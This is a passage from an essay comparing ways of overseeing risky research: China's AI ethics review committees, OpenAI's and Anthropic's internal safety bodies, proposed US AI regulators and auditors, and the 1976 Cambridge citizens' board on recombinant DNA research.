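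The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it, and it must give reasons for a refusal. Geopolitechs translates the second outcome as approval after modification, but the ministry's explanation, 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes a second review after the changes. On that reading, the committee could still refuse the project after the applicant has made the changes.

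An applicant who objects to a decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it makes a new decision within seven working days. Neither set of measures provides an appeal to any other body.

The committee normally checks on an approved project at least once a year and can suspend or end it. Two committee members can approve a low-risk project, but if they have doubts or disagree, the case goes to a full meeting. Organisations that run a project together may accept each other's reviews. This saves work, but it lets the partners take the project to the most lenient committee.

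The measures set no penalty specifically for missing the deadline, and an organisation that proceeds without approval commits a violation. If a committee does not respond, the project is therefore blocked. Under Sahoo and colleagues' rule for defence grants, it would be allowed to go ahead.

### The two-thirds rule

Under the 2023 measures, a decision needs the votes of at least two thirds of the members present, and at least five members must attend. If $n$ members attend, a decision takes $\lceil 2n/3 \rceil$ votes, which is two thirds of $n$ rounded up. The smallest group that can hold up an approval is

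$$n - \lceil 2n/3 \rceil + 1.$$

| Members present | Votes needed for a decision | Members who can hold up an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |

With seven members present, five must agree to approve a project, so three can hold up an approval. Sahoo and colleagues' charter also requires five votes, out of eight, but to stop a project rather than approve it.

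A refusal also needs a two-thirds majority. If four of seven members favour the delivery system and three oppose it, the committee has neither approved nor refused it. The company still can't begin, and it may never receive written reasons, because the committee only has to give them for decisions. Even a request for changes would take five votes. A minority can therefore stop a project without defending its position to anybody outside the committee.

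The 2026 measures keep the minimum attendance of five but set no voting threshold. Because the 2023 measures govern anything the 2026 measures don't cover, the two-thirds rule still applies to company and university committees. It is less clear whether the rule binds the service centres, which "may" work along the same lines as a committee.

### The government's second review

Some projects also have to pass a panel of experts organised by the government. The 2023 list of such projects covers seven areas, including research on altering human embryos and trials of brain implants. The 2026 list has three kinds of AI project:

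- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or influence social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

An organisation applies for this re-examination after its committee has passed the project. Companies owned by the central government and institutions directly under central bodies apply to a ministry, and everyone else applies to the provincial authorities. The panel has at least five experts, none of them from the committee that passed the project. Two thirds of all the panel's experts, including any who are absent, must support its opinion. The authorities should reply within 30 days, and the organisation's committee must base its final decision on the panel's opinion.

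The panel re-examines a listed project only if the committee has approved it. It can therefore stop a project that the committee was too lenient in passing, but it cannot reverse a refusal that was too strict. The panel has a reason to be lenient itself, because it must consider whether the committee took account of China's technological development needs.

Many commercial products may avoid the panel. An organisation can skip re-examination if the state already checks a technology's ethics when registering or licensing it, as it may for generative AI services. The ministry describes this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. An ordinary regulator then makes the final decision, rather than a panel with experts in ethics and law.

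### Who appoints the members and who can see their work

A committee needs at least seven members. They must include specialists in the relevant science, people with a background in ethics or law, people of different genders, and people from other organisations. An AI committee also needs experts in AI technology and its applications, and a committee in an ethnic minority area needs members who know local conditions. No seat is reserved for a layperson or for someone the technology would affect, so the delivery company could fill its committee without including a rider.

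Neither set of measures specifies who appoints the members. CSET's translation states that members "may be re-elected", but the text doesn't describe an election or who would vote in one. In practice, the employer probably chooses them, as American universities do for their ethics boards.

SenseTime, a Chinese company that began with face recognition, set up its committee in January 2020, before either set of measures. According to SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance*, the internal members are senior leaders of departments closely related to ethics and governance. The board of directors or at least two internal members nominate the outside members, who are experts from universities, technology companies or think tanks. According to another SenseTime page, the committee has six members, one fewer than the minimum the government later set. Two of the six are external advisers.

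Members serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed, with no stated limit. The measures do not restrict early removal, so an employer could remove a member who opposed a profitable project, or decline to renew the member's term. Employers must ensure that the committee can work independently, and anyone who obstructs a review can face penalties, but these protections depend on whether officials choose to enforce them.

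An organisation must make its review system and procedures public, but the measures do not require it to publish minutes, votes or decisions. It must register the committee's membership and charter and details of listed projects on a national platform, and submit a report by the end of March each year. The platform should help officials notice a committee that never meets. The measures give the public no right to read what organisations submit, but anyone may report a suspected violation.

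The committee answers to its employer, and both answer to provincial departments and national ministries. Authorities can penalise members who abuse their power or neglect their duties. SESEC notes that the 2026 measures set no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

### Early evidence

China was still building this system in 2026. In May the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) that the industry ministry had begun a pilot programme in regions with national AI pilot zones. The programme's tasks included guiding organisations to set up committees, exploring service centres and improving how organisations report on their reviews. In August a vice minister, Xin Guobin, described efforts to organise reviews in several cities, according to *China has formulated nearly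 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026).

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 measures, unveiled its own academic ethics review committee in July 2026 (王, 2026, *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌*). The academy may have reviewed research in other ways before then, but the date suggests that even the bodies behind the measures took time to set up committees.

Neither these announcements nor the ministry's explanation mentions an AI project that a committee refused. SenseTime describes ethics reviews across its product lines but does not say how many it has carried out or how many products failed. Committees may have refused projects in private, or persuaded developers to change them. The annual reports might show this, but they go to the government, so outsiders cannot tell whether a committee is strict or inactive.

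In November 2026 a new national society for science and technology ethics held its first conference, at Fudan University in Shanghai. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said there that the field had enough consensus but too little action, according to *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026). Jiang argued that ethical principles are hard to apply without specific measures, and that technology is changing faster than the rules. Jiang wanted markets, society and citizens to share in governance while the government controlled the most serious matters.

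The complaint applies to the committees' own criteria, since two committees could disagree about whether the delivery system has "social value" and both be following the rules. The government is responding by developing detailed standards, which it encourages companies to help write. SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* mentions that the company sits on the industry ministry's technical committee for AI standards. Companies know the technology well, but they would be helping to write the tests that their own committees apply.

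### The official case and outside criticism

The ministry argues that ethics review will contain risks such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes while helping the AI industry to develop. It also offers training, testing tools and help for small companies. This support is sensible, because a start-up with ten employees cannot easily assemble a committee of seven that includes a lawyer and an ethicist. But the ministry is also responsible for the industry's growth, so it has reasons to want approvals, as does an American university that earns money from the research it reviews.

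CSET is more critical. Its introduction to the 2025 draft says that the committees must confirm that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The measures themselves refer to public order and require researchers to obey the constitution and the law, without using CSET's phrase. CSET's reading is still plausible, because officials of a one-party state ultimately decide what public order requires. The list's entry for systems that can mobilise public opinion covers both a network of fake accounts spreading lies and an app that helps residents organise against a polluting factory.

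Geopolitechs finds the criteria broadly similar to Western ones, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, but with more emphasis on control and preventing risk. This is compatible with CSET's reading, because a committee could protect both riders from an exploitative algorithm and the government from its critics.

### Safeguards without elections

The committees are authorised from above. The state or the Communist Party appoints the leaders of companies owned by the central government, as CSET explains in a note to its translation. Those leaders presumably choose the committee, and a ministry organises any re-examination. The committee's authority therefore comes from the same leadership that oversees the ministry, whereas the authority of Michigan State University's biosafety committee comes ultimately from voters.

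Fixed terms and mixed membership can still improve decisions. A lawyer from another organisation may notice a risk that the company's engineers overlooked, and the conflict-of-interest rules should keep members from judging their own projects. These safeguards mainly limit the influence of members' and employers' self-interest, and offer little to someone who thinks the government has chosen the wrong grounds for refusal. Neither the riders nor a developer whose project is refused can vote out the officials who wrote the criteria, though the developer can return with a better plan.

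Community control would be hard to add. The 2026 measures mention public participation only in an article about publicity and education. They also invite "social organisations" concerned with science to help develop standards, but CSET says such groups must register with the government and work under state or Party oversight. A riders' association with a seat on the committee would therefore depend on the same authorities as the committee.

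The public could comment on the August 2025 draft. The final version adds a separate test for privacy, but the ministry did not say in its explanation whether public comments led to the change.

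## Committees and trustees that can stop an AI company

The leading American AI companies have set up bodies to restrain themselves, mostly without being legally required to. OpenAI has a committee that can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic has a trust that chooses most of the company's directors. A refusal by either body could affect far more people than a refusal by a university committee, because hundreds of millions of people use these companies' products.

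### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of this company and can appoint and remove all its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation. A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general explicitly authorizes the committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee can therefore judge whether the thresholds are strict enough, as well as whether staff followed them.

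However, OpenAI doesn't need the committee's approval for each release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough. If the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead, so to stop it, the members have to learn of a danger in time and then contradict the chief executive.

Voters had a small, indirect part in creating this power. The elected attorneys general of California and Delaware both reviewed the restructuring, and California's agreed to the memorandum. But neither picks the committee's members. The foundation's directors presumably fill vacancies on their own board, as at many American foundations, so voters who think the committee too timid or too strict cannot vote its members out.

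Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the nonprofit's role better than earlier proposals, which would have reduced it mainly to handing out grants. But she said it was hard for people on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly separated the two boards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

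Legal authority may also fail when somebody uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode did not test a safety veto. It did show that employees and investors could defeat directors who had the legal power to act. A committee that delayed one model would be asking for much less than a new chief executive, and might survive the dispute.

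Outsiders cannot tell how often the committee has intervened, because it doesn't publish its decisions. According to a critical article in Just Security, the committee's existence did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. The members may have examined and accepted those features, or they may never have discussed them.

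The committee also depends on employees to report problems, and its power to halt a release is of little use if they are afraid to do so. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied working with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of continuing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

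### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. The founders thought this was not enough, so the company created a trust with places for five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic.

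The trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, enough to outvote the others. The trustees do not approve models, so the trust is not quite a veto committee. Anthropic must notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). But the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Managers may therefore be able to decide without a vote by the trust's directors.

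Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic stated when it announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment. Dahl worried about this kind of self-selection among guardians. Trustees serve for one year at a time.

A trustee who wants another year must satisfy the other trustees, who are no more answerable to the public, so short terms do not add the accountability they usually do for officials. A trustee who often disagreed with the majority could lose the seat within a year. Frazier called the selection of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

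Stockholders can also check the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a safeguard that requires a supermajority of stockholders, which grows as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. Stockholders would therefore find it hardest to check the trustees when the trustees' decisions mattered most. This sensibly protects the trust from investors who want faster profits, but it also protects trustees who make bad choices.

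### What the share listing left in place

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its filing created five classes of common stock, of which only one was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who holds each class and what it can decide:

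| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Investors, including the public | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

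The trust kept its four board seats. The co-founders control the other three if they vote together, because the remaining stockholders have only 49.9% of the votes. People who bought shares in the offering gained no power to decide who sits on the board.

These numbers may understate the founders' influence over the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On this reading, the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and then the trust will run it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, although the filing lists AI safety among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise.

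Founders need their employees' support, so employees can check them by refusing to give it. But employees also have an interest in the company's success, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their influence to restore the chief executive.

The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but for some months before the listing it did not have one. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, because a director had resigned in May. The other three seats were occupied, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie, so a plan supported by the other three directors would have passed even if all of the trust's directors had opposed it.

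The trust agreement was not public at the time. Loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let stockholders override the trust without its consent, and concluded that any such procedure must be in the unpublished agreement. Critics could therefore learn the trustees' names and general purpose, but not who could overrule them.

### Advisers whom the company chose

In 2019 Google announced a less powerful body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It closed the council a week later, after strong resistance to some of its members. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists it among several failures of such boards. Because the council could only advise, the dispute was about who should be on it rather than how much power its members had.

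Google had picked the members itself. People who objected to a member had no formal way to challenge the appointment, and Google could end the experiment as easily as it had begun it. A public comment period before the appointments, such as Brown favours for bioethics councils, might have settled the dispute before the membership was final, but it could also have let campaigners exclude anyone whose politics they disliked. Appointment by parliament, as with the German Ethics Council, doesn't prevent such disputes, but critics can at least take them to the people who made the choice.

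Having popular members is not enough to let an ethics board stop a company. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for AI and policing for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans to put Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Resignation was probably their strongest sanction, but it also ended their influence. Axon later announced a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

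Some internal bodies refuse more than outside advisers do. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Difficult cases go to the chief executive. The reviewers know the products and can act before a sale, which Stanford's panel could not do for the stress sensor. But police who wanted the technology and residents who feared it would both have had to accept the decision of a company they did not control.

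### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019. One member, the constitutional law professor Kenji Yoshino, told Lawfare in 2026 that the board's 20 members judge Meta's decisions about users' posts against the company's own rules and international human rights law. He compares this to a court reviewing legislation. Meta must follow the board's decisions on whether to leave up or take down a post, but it can reject the board's broader recommendations.

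In September 2026, Suzanne Nossel, another member of the Oversight Board, drew on the board's experience in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not act on a later temptation. On 1 October, the board published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

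The practical terms are clearest in an article from that July. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, propose independent bodies that would take specific decisions about AI under these conditions:

- **Funding:** the company commits the money irrevocably, so it cannot take the money back after an unwelcome decision.
- **Selection:** the body controls its own membership and includes people from different regions and cultures.
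- **Terms:** members serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody can remove them without cause.
- **Decisions:** the body publishes its reasons and distinguishes binding decisions from advice, and the company responds publicly to both.

These conditions would fix several faults that Yoshino and Lemos find in Anthropic's trust. They call it "genuinely innovative" but criticise its one-year terms, its unpublished agreement and the stockholders' little-understood powers to override the trust.

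The condition on selection is harder to defend democratically, because a body that controls its own membership is independent of everyone, not just the company. Yoshino and Lemos try to limit the members' discretion by having them, like judges, apply standards written by others, in this case standards from outside the company such as human rights law, which governments have accepted. But human rights law offers little guidance on how much risk of a biological weapon is acceptable in exchange for a better model, so members would often have to rely on their own views.

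The Oversight Board has a longer record than any comparable AI body. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. But in January 2025, before that count, Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without the board's input. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The board could make binding decisions about individual posts but could not stop Meta from changing its policies. An AI company could similarly give a committee the final decision on one release while keeping control of what it trains next.

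### An industry-funded body

Several proposals in 2026 would move the decision outside the companies. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulator. Brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies' own Standards Authority for Frontier AI is also modelled on FINRA.

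The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a plan in which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for deployment in the United States. A private body could then keep a model off the American market by refusing to approve it, and would need much more authority than a testing service does.

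The Council's experts worry about the funding, which they compare to the way companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to solve this problem by requiring public governors to outnumber industry ones, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. The experts would have industry pay for shared testing equipment and neutral sources fund the standards. One of them, Vinh Nguyen, told Lawfare that evaluation needs "more voices outside of the frontier labs and the governments".

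Different funding would not by itself give the public a say. The experts point out that people would distrust a body that tests only for the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Other countries would have even less reason to accept its verdicts, since they would have no part in choosing its governors.

### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Members of Congress have proposed public regulators instead. As of 4 December 2026 there were three major proposals, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they would do:

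- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act would set a much stricter default than OpenAI does. Under the Act, a regulator could hold up a model by failing to act, unless the law set a deadline, whereas OpenAI's committee has to intervene to stop one.

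Gadinis argues that any federal regulator would put AI under the president's control, since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 let the president dismiss the head of almost every agency. The president would still have some control over the industry-funded body, because in the version that Gadinis attributes to the Treasury, it would report to a Treasury official whom the president could dismiss.

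Gadinis prefers the model of international accounting standards. Professional bodies began writing these in 1973, and for decades the organisation was a kind of club. In 2001 the organisation cut its board's ties to the industry that funded it by requiring members to work full-time, give up their positions at firms and draw salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over board appointments, but no other power. An AI version of the organisation would write the standards, and independent auditors would check whether each company met them.

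The three designs would place the power of appointment and dismissal in different hands:

| Proposed body | Who would choose its head | Who could dismiss its head | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded standards body | Its own board, if it followed FINRA | The same board | Testing at first, later a condition of deployment |
| Regulator in the Commerce Department | The president or the commerce secretary | The president | Could block dangerous models |
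| Board on the accounting model | Probably a private foundation, with a veto for public regulators | Probably the foundation | None directly; auditors check compliance |

The Commerce Department's regulator is the most directly accountable to voters, who elect the president and the members of Congress who would define its powers. But its power rests with one official, who can lose the job overnight and so may hesitate to block an AI model that the president wants released. The accounting model makes such pressure harder to apply and keeps a limited public check on appointments, but citizens would hardly know which regulator to blame for a bad board member. It would also grant less power than the bills would, because somebody else would still have to require companies to obey the standards.

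### Auditors chosen by the companies

The White House is meanwhile relying on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 companies signed an accord with President Trump, which the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

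An auditor a company hires can report a danger but normally cannot forbid a release, and the company can choose a different auditor next time. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes ways to make evaluators who work inside AI companies less dependent on those companies. Under its conditions, an AI company should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. The letter also calls for each company to have evaluators from several organisations, all free to disclose their disagreements.

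Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that these conditions go far enough in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The forum has twelve member organisations, many of which, Bak-Coleman argues, belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI. Some people also appear at more than one organisation. The head of one, Page Hedley, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Evaluators who share donors and colleagues could make the same mistake, so hiring more of them would add less independence than it seems to. These connections don't prove that an evaluator will be lenient, and donors who fear AI may well prefer strict ones.

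### Speed and the power to dismiss

Companies can act before a legislature has agreed on a definition of the danger. According to Gadinis, Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release in April 2026 and limited it to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It widened access in July, after the federal government approved. Anthropic did not need a statute on model releases to make the original decision, and the people who made it could study the model directly. Outside evaluators usually see a model only if the company lets them, under a confidentiality agreement.

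A company could use the same discretion to reach the opposite decision next time. Its managers might decide after a competitor's release that waiting no longer helps anyone, and the public could not replace them or the trustees above them. Customers can leave and employees can protest, but a person harmed by someone else's use of a model may be neither a customer nor an employee. A public regulator would be slower and would know less at first, although evaluators inside the companies could narrow the gap. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

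## The citizens' board that reviewed genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts

An elected body can also act quickly. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the most advanced genetic research in the country, about a month after a newspaper article drew attention to it. The council then asked a board of local residents, none of them research scientists, whether the work was safe enough to continue. The board could only advise the nine elected councillors, who kept the veto.

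### The laboratory and the hearings

Early in 1976 Harvard planned to convert part of its Biological Laboratories for experiments with recombinant (cut and joined) DNA. The new rooms would meet the P3 standard, the second strictest of four levels of physical containment, with controlled access and air pressure low enough to keep air from flowing out. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), Harvard announced a public meeting about the plan in a local newspaper's classified advertisements. The notice mentioned tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA, and few people came.

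Harvard's biologists disagreed about the danger. Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee discuss it. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then called for public hearings. He had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. His voters in industrial East Cambridge had long complained that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put workplaces.

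The first hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH released its safety guidelines for the research. Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their technical abbreviations, and asked whether they could guarantee there was no risk. Mark Ptashne, the molecular biologist behind the laboratory, replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did.

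Clem later said in a television interview, replayed in the Distillations podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how the safety guidelines had been written. At the hearing he asked Maxine Singer, who was presenting the guidelines for the NIH, whether she believed in civilian control of the military. He meant that people with an interest in an activity should not also regulate it. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who opposed the research, argued that choosing a pipette was a scientific issue but deciding to go ahead with the research was not.

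Dahl made much the same distinction, but it didn't settle everything in Cambridge. The councillors still needed to know how likely an accident was, and Nobel laureates were giving them opposite answers.

The hearings were also less open than they looked. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wanted a much wider ban, so it had its own reasons to criticize the hearings.

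### A halt by five votes to four

Vellucci proposed stopping all recombinant DNA work in the city for two years. Ptashne objected that this would shut down many low-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT as well. On 7 July the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium only on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, P4 being the strictest level.

According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the two universities agreed to the halt at the council's request. The halt was formally voluntary, but the universities had good reason to comply, because the council could have used the broad powers Massachusetts cities had to prohibit anything that might injure public health.

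Some accounts say the moratorium lasted three months and others say six. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* explains that the council extended the original three months by another three. In January 1977 the council added 30 days, after rejecting Vellucci's request for 90. The default favoured the researchers, since the moratorium would end unless the councillors publicly voted to renew it.

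### How the city manager chose the board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The council appoints the city manager, so the board's authority came from the voters through the council and then Sullivan. In his letter of 6 August to the councillors, Sullivan explained unusually clearly why he chose one kind of committee over another (City of Cambridge, 1976).

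Some people had advised Sullivan to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. He rejected this because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists because the subject was complex. Sullivan rejected that too. The council had taken up the issue because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

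He therefore approached residents from different occupations and parts of the city, including a nurse who was also a social worker, a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a structural engineer, a specialist in infectious diseases and a member of a neighbourhood committee. Some had held public office. Daniel Hayes, a businessman, had been mayor, and Cornelia Wheeler had been a city councillor and chaired the health and hospitals committee.

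Sources disagree about how many members the board had. Science for the People counted nine, *Time* eight, and Cambridge Day, a local news site looking back after 50 years, seven. Sullivan's letter numbers its appointees from one to nine. The count of eight probably excludes the first chairman, Francis Comunale, who gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, according to Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977). Park and Thacher also describe the board as having equal numbers of men and women, which is true only if Comunale is left out. The board most likely had nine appointees, of whom eight could vote. Hayes was chairing it by January.

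Comunale's conflict arose partly from the board's design. He was the city's commissioner of health and hospitals, and the board's role under the letter was to advise the commissioner, so he would have been voting on advice to himself.

Sahoo and colleagues' charter also has eight votes, but affected communities hold only two of them. In Cambridge, all eight voters lived in the city that an accident would have harmed, and none did the kind of research under review.

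### What the board could do

Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The board could ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory designs, take questions from residents, and, with his approval, hire consultants and clerks. It had no power to stop an experiment or to make a university hand over a document. The letter sets no terms of office, but term limits would have made little difference because the board had one job and expected to finish it.

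Sullivan also planned to ask the universities to invite the city's health commissioner to every meeting of their own biosafety committees and to send the commissioner the minutes promptly.

The board met twice a week for about four months, partly in public and partly in private. It spent 100 hours on the subject, more than most elected councillors could give a single issue. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, and then deliberated for 25 hours.

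Having experts on both sides helped the members see through the experts' claims. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic who sat on the board, wrote in a comment printed with Park and Thacher's article that many assurances of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory or limited data. Some members doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in an ordinary laboratory. People without training in biology can notice such gaps, but it's much harder if all the experts they hear from agree.

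The board was also better placed than a university committee to set aside the universities' interests. According to Scheffler, its report stated that members had never let themselves worry that the universities might lose money or researchers if the city banned the work. Most members of an IRB work for the institution that would bear those losses.

### The report and the ordinance

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead, under the NIH guidelines and further conditions. The most important, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*, was that every P3 experiment use a specially weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Hayes called this an extra caution that would cause researchers little trouble. The board also asked for health monitoring, stronger safety committees at the universities and a new citywide committee.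 It recommended that the federal government set rules for private industry, which the NIH guidelines did not cover, and create a national registry of laboratory workers so that researchers could detect illnesses that took years to appear.

Scientists on both sides praised the board's work. Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had educated itself and shown sober judgement. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. His only reservation was that he thought the weakened strain made P3 rules safe enough for P4 experiments. Their praise is better evidence of the board's competence than the later safety record, because a careless board might also have approved the research and been lucky.

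In its report, the board said philosophical issues, such as whether genetic engineering was right, were outside its remit, but it insisted that decisions about risk "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

Only the council could turn the recommendations into law. On 7 February Vellucci tried again to ban the research completely and lost. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that all nine councillors then voted for the ordinance, including Vellucci, who filed an affidavit recording that he still opposed it. Ackermann argued that the city couldn't stop the research, because scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

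The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding in Cambridge, added the board's conditions and banned P4 research. It also created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the universities' committees. According to a library note on the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology*, the universities' committees had to include representatives of laboratory technicians, who were among the people most likely to be exposed in an accident.

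### What the city stopped

The *Crimson* and *Time* both describe the city's rules as only slightly stricter than the federal ones, but scientists who had to follow them were more concerned. Scheffler quotes a letter in which David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the ordinance forbade research that he wanted to do and that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, accepted that many local biologists felt severely handicapped compared with colleagues elsewhere. He thought that if no existing organism was safe enough for an experiment, that was a reason to create one.

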